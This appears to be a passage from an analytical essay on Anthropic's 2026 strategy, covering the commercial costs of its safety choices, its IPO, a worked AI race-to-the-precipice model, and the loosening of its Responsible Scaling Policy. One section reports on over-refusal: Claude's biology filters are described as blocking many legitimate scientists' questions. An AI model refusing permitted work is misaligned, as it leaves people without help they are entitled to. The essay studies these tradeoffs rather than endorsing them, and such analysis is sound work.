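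These choices best fit the second possibility, with ability mattering far more than anything else. An experiment that offered business buyers otherwise identical models from companies with different safety records, and measured what they paid, would settle the question, but nobody seems to have run one.

### The sales that Anthropic gave up

In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, reprinted in thezvi, Amodei listed safety decisions that he said were very costly to Anthropic. Four directly concern customers.

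| Decision | What outsiders can check | What depends on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting Mythos to selected partners until June | The announcement in April and the wider release in June | That it had such models in February, and how much of its lead it lost |
| Strict biology safeguards | How often Claude refuses legitimate questions that rivals answer | How many customers left as a result |
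| Refusing Chinese-controlled companies | The policy itself | How well Anthropic enforces it, and the several hundred million dollars it lost |
| Keeping two limits on military use | The lost contract and the sworn statements about particular deals | The forecast of billions in lost revenue |

Amodei thinks the Mythos delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lead is valuable because customers pay most for a model that nobody else can match. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it was holding Mythos back, so the company could clearly survive the delay. The cost is the extra money it would have earned without the delay, which even Anthropic can only estimate. Mowshowitz suspects that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several of these cases, which would make the sacrifices smaller than they look.

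Claude's biology safeguards are the best example of caution that hurts a company commercially. Suppose a million biology questions arrive in a day, all from scientists except ten from people planning an attack. A filter strict enough to catch nearly all ten might also block 2% of the innocent questions, or about 20,000. The scientists whose questions are blocked lose out, while the benefit goes to people who will never know they were in danger. Amodei says that biologists joke about how restrictive Claude is and that competitors sometimes advertise their looser rules to win customers.

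This is a small race to the bottom, and Anthropic's place at the frontier has not ended it. Rivals have copied practices that did little harm to their business, but here they have a commercial reason to keep their safeguards weaker. A law that required similar safeguards of everyone would remove that advantage.

Other companies also give up sales for safety. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that in late September OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Los Angeles Times says the model had done badly in safety tests. OpenAI may have acted partly because of its accidents that summer, but a delay by Anthropic's closest competitor makes Anthropic's own delays less risky for its business.

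### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks of investing. Anthropic mentions its "Company Purpose", developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times in its 318-page prospectus, by the Los Angeles Times' count. It also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose. The Greek site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic presents its mission as an advantage in recruiting talented people and lists drifting from it as a threat to the company's success.

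Anthropic says on its website, in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, that building reliable and trustworthy systems is a shared responsibility "and the market agrees". It was more guarded in its prospectus about whether safety makes money, saying only that it believes the market "will reward it". Wang and Soni report that the company called the returns on its safety investments unclear and did not disclose how much it spends on them. Anthropic had said earlier that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. At that level, safety research costs little compared with staying at the frontier.

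Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Lawyers encourage such restraint because shareholders can sue over broken promises. Even so, if Anthropic had expected investors to admire its sacrifices, it would probably have drawn more attention to them.

### How the stock market responded

Investors were keen to buy shares in Anthropic's IPO. The company priced them at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. It raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

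Earlier changes in the expected valuation had more to do with money than with safety. The Paypers reports that investors lowered their estimates from as much as $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances in October. Investors lowered their estimates again after technology shares fell on 5 November. Analysts mostly attributed the demand to the company's growth. One suggested in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) that some buyers simply did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

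If investors valued caution for itself, they might pay more per dollar of revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including shares promised to employees, or 22 times its annualized revenue. At the first day's close, it was worth 27 times. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times its revenue by its own accounting, or 18 times if partner sales are counted in full. Anthropic may have had a small premium, but the difference depends on the accounting, and investors may also have expected Anthropic to grow faster.

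Investors reacted badly to the prospect of an industry-wide slowdown. AI shares fell sharply in September after Amodei called for one and Altman and Musk agreed, according to Dagens PS. Investors can evidently accept a cautious company that keeps growing, but slower progress across the industry would reduce the profits they expect.

Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told the Associated Press, in remarks reported by the Los Angeles Times, that AI companies were using calls for caution to present themselves as the safest bet for investors. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research was more doubtful, telling the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise the question of whether AI companies can keep expanding. Both men treat safety as something that affects profit. That gives investors a reason to want models that don't embarrass their makers, but little reason to want protection against harms the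 company would never have to pay for.

Shareholders cannot make Anthropic less cautious by voting, because the founders control the company. Customers can put more direct pressure on it because, as Anthropic warned investors, many of them can stop buying at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

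## Whether competing at the frontier speeds up the race

The central objection to seeking influence by building frontier AI is that it speeds up the race. Anthropic keeps its customers by releasing better models, and each one puts pressure on rivals to release theirs sooner. A strong competitor also draws money and talented people into the field. If dangerous AI arrives earlier as a result, researchers and governments have less time to prepare, so the benefit of Anthropic's influence has to outweigh the harm from losing that time.

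A faster race can do harm if developers skip precautions to finish first, or if dangerous AI models arrive before anyone knows which precautions work. The best-known model of an AI race is about skipped precautions.

### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out this model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

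1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first.
4. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.
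5. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its average payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) for staying behind. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ ÷ e, so the leader sets s to Δ ÷ e, or to 1 if Δ ÷ e is above 1.

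For example, if the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%. With enmity back at 1, adding a third team with a capability of 0.8 would shrink the leader's gap to 0.1 and raise the chance of disaster to 90%. A third team with a capability of 0.5 would not change the risk, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up.

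The next table gives the average chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% |

In this model, more teams raise the danger because the best two tend to be closer in ability. Information about the teams' positions also raises it, because teams cut more corners when they can see that the race is close. The effect of information can be large when ability matters more than risk-taking. If μ, the importance of ability relative to risk-taking, is 4, two teams with no information both choose complete safety, while two that know their positions have a 23% chance of disaster.

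Adding a team can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and cares little who wins (e = 0.1, with μ back at 1), a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions.

### What the race model leaves out

In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, each team chooses its safety level once, and no government intervenes. Precautions slow a team down but never win it customers or recruits, and no team can copy another team's precautions. The model therefore includes the harm that critics fear from another competitor but excludes the benefit that Amodei claims, so it cannot settle whether Anthropic should compete.

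Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated AI safety as a collective action problem. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another and if a company loses little by being careful when others are not. A respected lab might help with both by showing that a company can be careful without losing much, and by letting in outsiders who can confirm that the lab is being careful.

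*To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) models a race in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. Unsafe developers moved faster but risked setbacks and being caught. When the race could be won quickly, developers who ignored safety tended to come out ahead, and regulation helped only under some conditions. In longer races, society would sometimes benefit from more risk-taking. The benefit of slowing a race therefore depends on how near its end is and how dangerous the unsafe work is.

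Neither the original model nor these refinements put a value on a lost month of preparation, which needs a separate calculation.

### How many months the influence is worth

Suppose a safeguard cuts the risk of catastrophe by 30% wherever developers use it. If developers responsible for 40% of the risk adopt it, total risk is 1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.88 of what it would be without the safeguard. If a lab's influence raises that share to 70%, total risk falls from 0.88 to 0.79, a reduction of about 10%.

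Now suppose that each month of preparation before the dangerous models arrive cuts the remaining risk by 2%. The number of lost months that would cancel the improvement is:

months = ln(old risk factor ÷ new risk factor) ÷ −ln(1 − monthly cut)

With these figures, the lab lowers the total risk if it shortens the race by less than ln(0.88 ÷ 0.79) ÷ −ln(0.98), or about 5.3 months. All the inputs are invented, and changing any of them can change this threshold a great deal.

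| Change to the example | Risk factor, before and after | Lost months that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 → 0.79 | 5.3 |
| The safeguard cuts risk by 60% | 0.76 → 0.58 | 13.4 |
| The safeguard cuts risk by 5% | 0.98 → 0.965 | 0.8 |
| A month of preparation cuts risk by 1% | 0.88 → 0.79 | 10.7 |
| A month of preparation cuts risk by 5.6% | 0.88 → 0.79 | 1.9 |
| A near-frontier lab would have raised adoption to 60% anyway | 0.82 → 0.79 | 1.8 |

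The last row applies to a lab choosing between leading and trailing. The lab should count only the adoption that it would not have achieved by trailing and only the extra months lost because it leads.

Amodei's own view of how much extra time would help suggests that speeding up AI development adds considerable risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that the extra year or two he hopes to gain by pacing could "greatly reduce the risk". If that means one year would halve the risk, each extra month would cut the remaining risk by about 5.6%, and losing two months would more than cancel the gain in the main example.

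But some lost months matter more than others because, as Amodei argues, researchers could learn little about later dangers from the models of 2023. Suppose competition in 2023 brought every later model forward by three months. Lawmakers and people building defences would have three months less, but researchers would still have as long as before to study strong models before critical ones arrived. Competition in 2026 is more likely to shorten that period, which is the most valuable one by Amodei's reasoning.

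### The early restraint and the disputed assurances

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it right away. By its own account in *Core views on AI safety*, it prioritized safety research over a public release. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, only users Anthropic approved could try the first Claude, and the general public had to wait for Claude 2 in July 2023.

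OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success set off a rush of investment across the industry. If an earlier release of Claude would have had a similar effect, Anthropic delayed the rush by roughly half a year at most by holding it back. In doing so, Anthropic sacrificed the chance to own the first famous chatbot. One lab can't delay such a rush for long when a competitor is about to release something similar.

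Some people believed that this restraint was a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, thought the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern came to a similar understanding from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to move first. Some Anthropic employees later said that this had been a working priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

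Since two people came away with similar impressions, Amodei probably did describe such a policy. But both accounts describe private conversations, and an investor who hopes for a promise can easily mistake a description of current plans for one. If Amodei knew that his listeners had taken it as a promise, he should have corrected them.

Claude 2 was consistent with the policy because it was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was not, because Anthropic presented it as better than its rivals on most common tests. Anthropic has advanced the frontier repeatedly since then. So although its restraint in 2022 is good evidence of what its leaders thought about racing at the time, it is poor evidence of how the company behaves now.

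### Money, chips and coding agents

Anthropic has attracted enormous investment. According to Dubach, it raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021 and was valued at $380 billion in February 2026. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, reprinted in thezvi, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a team designing Anthropic's own chips.

Some of Anthropic's funding would have gone to other AI companies if Anthropic had not existed, and chips that Anthropic buys are not available to OpenAI. Anthropic has therefore added less to the field than it has spent. The gap is largest in the short run, when chips are scarce. Over time, large orders encourage suppliers to build more factories and data centres, which speeds up every company.

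Pressure on rivals is easiest to see in coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed with a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google with Gemini CLI in June. The order is consistent with the claim that Anthropic sped up its rivals, but OpenAI had built a coding model called Codex in 2021, and every AI company could see that programmers would pay for such tools. Claude Code's success may only have led rivals to release their products a few months sooner than they otherwise would have.

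The labs then responded quickly to each other's releases. In March 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #159* that GPT-5.4 gave OpenAI a plausible claim to having the best model again. The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and announced Mythos. Mowshowitz also noted in *AI #165* that Elon Musk's SpaceX was buying Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool.

The same newsletter mentioned that Google DeepMind's staff used Claude, while the rest of Google had only Gemini. This speeds up the race more directly than rivalry does, because a competitor can use Anthropic's best public model to build its own next one. A near-frontier lab would give its rivals much less help of this kind, since they would already have better models.

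OpenAI's reported use of a training method that makes models harder to understand is the response that should worry Anthropic most. Obsolete linked it to OpenAI falling behind. The race model predicts this behaviour from a runner-up, though the report alone does not prove the motive.

### Claude's part in building its successors

Anthropic also uses Claude to speed up its own research. Calvin cited a figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and complained about the computing power Anthropic uses to accelerate research. Amodei answered that these practices were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing.

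Research would go about 35% faster, not 26%, if those tasks used to take 26% of the time and Claude now finishes them instantly. Everything else would take as long as before, so the work would take 74% of the time it used to. The true effect would be smaller if people spend time checking Claude's work, and larger if Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't give a precise rate. Mint reports that Jacob Coxon, the engineer who resigned in September, found it strange how little programming he did himself while building frontier models. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026) reports that progress that summer was far faster than researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had expected. Since researchers at all three companies were surprised, Anthropic is probably not the only cause of the fast progress.

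Anthropic said in a June 2026 report that effectively slowing development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But Mint reports that the company worried a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors" catch up and leave everyone less safe.

### Whether others would have advanced anyway

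Anthropic's main reply to the objection is that its rivals would build the same models without it. The claim is plausible, though Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticizes Amodei for stating it flatly in a January 2026 essay. After the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. In the race model with full information, a third team adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of disaster, while a sixth adds only about 2.

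The claim is weaker as an account of how the race began. Amodei led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and the journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that he insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, although some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually. She found that Google's leaders were unwilling to invest on that scale until ChatGPT frightened them. By her account, several of Anthropic's founders helped start the race they later described as inevitable. That is a fair criticism of their judgement in 2020, but it does not show that the race would stop if Anthropic left it in 2026.

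Rivals may also change their speed in response to Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sam Altman signalled to his staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might slow its frontier work unilaterally. Altman had reasons of his own, including the Hugging Face attack, and the signal does not show that OpenAI slowed down. But if OpenAI is willing to slow down, Anthropic cannot treat OpenAI's pace as fixed when setting its own.

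It also matters who would take Anthropic's place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are closest to the front. Their safety frameworks received lower grades than Anthropic's, but the two companies are not the least cautious developers in the industry. A short delay by Anthropic would mostly help them, and Anthropic would have to delay much longer for xAI or DeepSeek to reach the front.

Epoch AI's review of hacking skills supports a very rough estimate of what Anthropic added. The gap between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 implies that Anthropic advanced the best available level of exploit development by about four months. That is less than the 5.3 months in the main example but more than the 1.8 months in the comparison with a near-frontier lab. The estimate covers only one skill and has wide margins of error. Because the trend includes earlier Claude models, the estimate also leaves out any acceleration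 they caused. Four months is long enough that proponents of the race-to-the-top argument cannot assume the acceleration is trivial.

### "You can't do safety from second place"

Even if a safety-focused lab should compete, it may not need to lead. The bluntest claim that it must lead is "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin lists the remark after the White House Accord without naming a speaker. Amodei took responsibility for it, but he may not have said it.

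The setting suggests the remark may have been about countries. The leaders of China and the United States had just met, and Mowshowitz's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* describes a private dinner at which Trump planned to press Amodei on the need to win. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO warns AI needs safeguards after Trump meeting* reports that on the day of the Accord, Amodei repeated Trump's line that "whoever wins AI, wins" and said America could "win safely". Anthropic had argued that a large American lead by 2028 would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on AI safety.

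If "second place" meant second to China, the remark supports limits on chip exports and implies nothing about whether Anthropic must beat OpenAI. Calvin's complaint makes more sense if the remark was about Anthropic's own position. In that case, it conflicts with Amodei's footnote about companies that are not in the lead, and with OpenAI's quick imitation of the RSP in 2023.

Mowshowitz uses Amodei's concession against him in thezvi, arguing that Anthropic's strategy makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks Anthropic is moving faster than it needs to, since a lab can spread good practices from second or joint first place. He also considers the practices Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". His view is similar to the case in the table where a safeguard cuts risk by only 5% and losing less than a month cancels the benefit.

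Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about whether safeguards will be enough. Amodei believes that careful engineering and good management can make the risks very small, so getting every developer to adopt them is very valuable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but expects later systems to need much more. Someone who shares his view should want time more than influence, unless that influence can slow development.

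The race model gives some support to staying second. The leader's safety level depends on how close the runner-up is and how badly it wants to win. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the runner-up is reckless, with an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.1. If the runner-up is a careful lab with an enmity of 0.2, the leader could choose 0.5 against that lab alone, but the reckless third team limits it to 0.3. The careful lab does no harm in second place, provided the leader trusts it not to cut corners.

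If the careful lab instead improves to 0.95 and overtakes a reckless rival at 0.9, it can stay ahead only by limiting its safety level to 0.05, however much it cares about safety. A narrow lead is therefore dangerous for a careful lab, which can take more precautions when its lead is wide. Amodei seems to accept this logic for countries, since he told ChinaTalk that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Anthropic used its lead to take precautions when it kept Mythos from general release.

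The best argument against deliberately staying second is that customers choose models mainly on ability, so a lab that always trailed would probably earn less, and might fall too far behind to study the most dangerous models or disclose them first. But no company has held the lead for long in 2026, so Anthropic has already spent part of the year in second place. It kept its revenue, its evaluators and its access to the White House through those periods, which suggests that a lab can wait a few months to answer a rival's release without losing them.

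## Whether safety commitments survive competition

A lab that gains influence by building frontier models makes AI safer only if it keeps using that influence for safety. Critics of Anthropic expect competition to weaken its safety commitments over time, even if its leaders mean well.

They describe a gradual process. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so the lab raises money from investors, who expect its revenue to keep growing. Revenue depends on releasing better models on time. A promise to stop under certain conditions doesn't affect revenue while those conditions are far away. As models approach them, the promise begins to threaten revenue, and the people who made it can rewrite it. They can do this without being dishonest, because by then they can usually find a respectable argument for the change.

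TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the history of the RSP with Anthropic's valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it promised to pause if its models became too dangerous, at $183 billion in September 2025, when the promise was still in place, and at $380 billion in February 2026, in a funding round that closed 12 days before Anthropic dropped the promise. TechTrenches does not claim that the money caused the change, and the dates alone are weak evidence, because the valuation rose so steadily that any change would have followed an increase. The content of the changes is more useful evidence. If competition is weakening the RSP, we would expect Anthropic to have loosened the promises that most hinder its ability to compete and kept or strengthened those that hinder it little.

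### Whether only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier

In a harsher version of the argument, money flows to whichever lab sacrifices least for safety. The others fall behind, so any lab still at the frontier behaves like a profit-maximizer, whatever its founders intended. Anthropic's strategy would then be hopeless, because the company would have influence only while it behaved like its rivals.

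How far this is true depends on the size of the sacrifice. Suppose a profit-maximizing lab triples its computing power every year, while a careful lab turns away some business and manages only 95% of that growth factor, or 2.85 instead of 3. The careful lab falls behind by:

lag in years = number of years × ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(3)

After four years the lab is about 2.2 months behind and still at or near the frontier. With only 70% of the rival's growth factor, it would be almost 16 months behind. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a lab can make many small sacrifices and only a few large ones before it falls far behind.

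Anthropic's record fits this. It has kept up with OpenAI while refusing Chinese-controlled customers and blocking many legitimate biology questions. The labs have also responded differently to the same pressure, which they could not do if competition left them no choice. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business rather than drop two limits on military use, while OpenAI signed with limits of its own. *AI #166*, by thezvi, reports that Google accepted all lawful uses and agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request, though it was under no deadline. So the harsher version is false as a general rule, at least over a few years. But a lab that pauses for six months loses all six months at once, so competition threatens a promise to pause more than any other kind.

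### The promise to pause and its replacement

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote on measuring risk, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and said it would use this exception only after consulting governments.

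Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British policy, called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still summarized the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3 on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety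 restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That is a good argument against a long pause but a weaker one against a short pause, because the least cautious developers are too far behind to take the lead in that time. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic rejected much the same reasoning in its footnote.

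Anthropic would still delay in some situations, all involving a "highly capable" model. In February, it defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
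| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor cannot show that its model is safe | No specific promise |

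Anthropic is most likely to face the situation in the last row. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company to have a lead of less than a month, which would hardly be clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. The condition in the second row is also hard to meet, because it covers every competitor. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each had an independent 70% chance of making a convincing case for safety, the chance that all four would do so is only 24%.

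Anthropic has therefore retained its promise to delay mainly for cases where it could delay without losing the lead, as the drift argument predicts.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so. That autumn it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. But outsiders can no longer tell in advance when Anthropic would have to slow down.

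### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic had published nine versions of the RSP by July 2026. The table lists the main changes, most of them taken from the log in the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between rounds of tests, instead of three | A new danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
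| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next danger level before reaching the current one | A new threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | – |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Roadmaps, risk reports and some external review |
| April 2026 | – | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
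| July 2026 | Only 200 or more employees must see complete risk reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a report |

Anthropic has mostly loosened its rules on what it may build and release, while mostly tightening those on what it must tell people. This also fits the drift argument, since a lab gives up much less by publishing a report than by stopping a release.

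Experience explains some of the changes too. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page to several lapses in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company writing the first policy of its kind was bound to get details wrong. But if Anthropic had only been correcting mistakes, it would probably have found more limits that were too weak, along with those that were too strict.

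Anthropic has also not been fully clear about dropping one promise. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth danger level, ASL-4, before training a model that reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it had not published the detailed warning signs for level 4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The policy's log records the decision to drop the promise under March 2025, but the summary of that revision on Anthropic's website mentions only the promise that replaced it.

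### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside reviewers

Under version 3, Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It grades itself against these goals and says they are not hard commitments. The first roadmap included ambitious research into protecting models from theft, and central records of all important AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were useful steps, but launching a project is much easier than protecting a model from a foreign intelligence agency.

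Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers that remain after Anthropic's precautions and explain whether the benefits justify them. Approval from the chief executive and one other officer is normally enough, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose similar risks anyway.

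External review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report and publish their opinion of its reasoning and of the redactions. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require external review, but it has since gone further than the rule requires by giving METR employee-level access. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

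These additions improve on the original RSP, which contained nothing as thorough. They make it easier for outsiders to see when Anthropic makes a dangerous decision, but they do not stop it from making one.

### What Anthropic thinks the policy achieved

When it published version 3, Anthropic (2026) also judged how well the original policy had worked. It had hoped for four things in 2023.

| Hope | Anthropic's assessment, February 2026 |
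|---|---|
| The RSP would force Anthropic itself to build better safeguards | It did, for example by prompting the company to develop filters against chemical and biological weapons |
| Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might later inform laws | They did, and California, New York and the EU now require such policies |
| Models that reached a danger threshold would help to convince others of the risk | Mostly not, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold |
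| Governments would help to coordinate the most demanding safeguards | Not so far; government action had been slow, with little progress at the federal level |

The third failure was partly scientific. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

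After two and a half years at or near the frontier, Anthropic thought its example had influenced other companies and, through them, some laws. It had not persuaded the federal government to act, and it gave that as one reason for weakening its own safety commitment. Mythos improved its record with the federal government six weeks later, but only as far as a voluntary testing order. A lack of influence over government therefore contributed to the loss of the commitment, whereas the race-to-the-top argument relies on influence to make such commitments easier to keep.

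### Objections to version 3

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who advocated the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the RSP and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

Anthropic did a lot to create that impression. The 2023 text made an exception for imminent catastrophe, which is far narrower than ordinary competition, and the company itself drew attention to its promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. But he argues that the change broke promises people had relied on and will make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. If so, it also reduced Anthropic's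 influence, because the company's plan for pacing depends on rivals believing that it will slow down when it says it will.

In the second part of his review, Mowshowitz describes version 3 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change any of it. Chris Painter of METR worried instead about the loss of fixed thresholds. Frontier Voices, citing Time, reports that he warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases without any single moment setting off an alarm.

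Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework does not bind its internal use of models. This is a serious complaint because Anthropic uses that framework, not the RSP, to meet laws such as California's SB 53. If Calvin is right, the state can do little to enforce Anthropic's more demanding promises. The RSP does cover some internal use, but as a voluntary promise. When Anthropic finds that a model doing large-scale autonomous research falls within the policy's scope, it has 30 days to discuss the model's risks.

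### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, 15 days before version 3 took effect. In his farewell letter, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organization, which he described as under constant pressure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reports that he wanted work that better reflected his values.

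The Decoder took the letter as a sign that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. That may be correct, but in the quoted passages he does not name a decision he opposed or mention the RSP. NDTV called the letter "rather cryptic" and said commentators had linked it to compromises on safety. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt the pressure that the drift argument describes, but not that he left because of the new policy.

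### Who could stop the drift

According to a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board could dismiss the chief executive while openly expecting shareholders to lose heavily, and still win in court if it had properly considered shareholders' interests. This protects directors who want to be careful but gives outsiders no way to force them to be.

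That job falls mainly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four directors under the arrangements for the stock market listing. The RSP also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly, and it lets the trust demand an external review, reject a proposed reviewer, and refuse to approve a risk report that relies on comparisons with rivals.

But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the RSP, so it could remove those further powers by rewriting the policy. The Trust had the same right to be consulted when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, and there is no public sign of whether it agreed with that change or just did not prevent it.

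The founders' voting control protects Anthropic from shareholders who want more profit, but not from pressure on the founders. They still need customers and new capital, and they were running the company when it rewrote the RSP. Whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments depends heavily on their judgement, and the Trust's directors are the main internal check on them.

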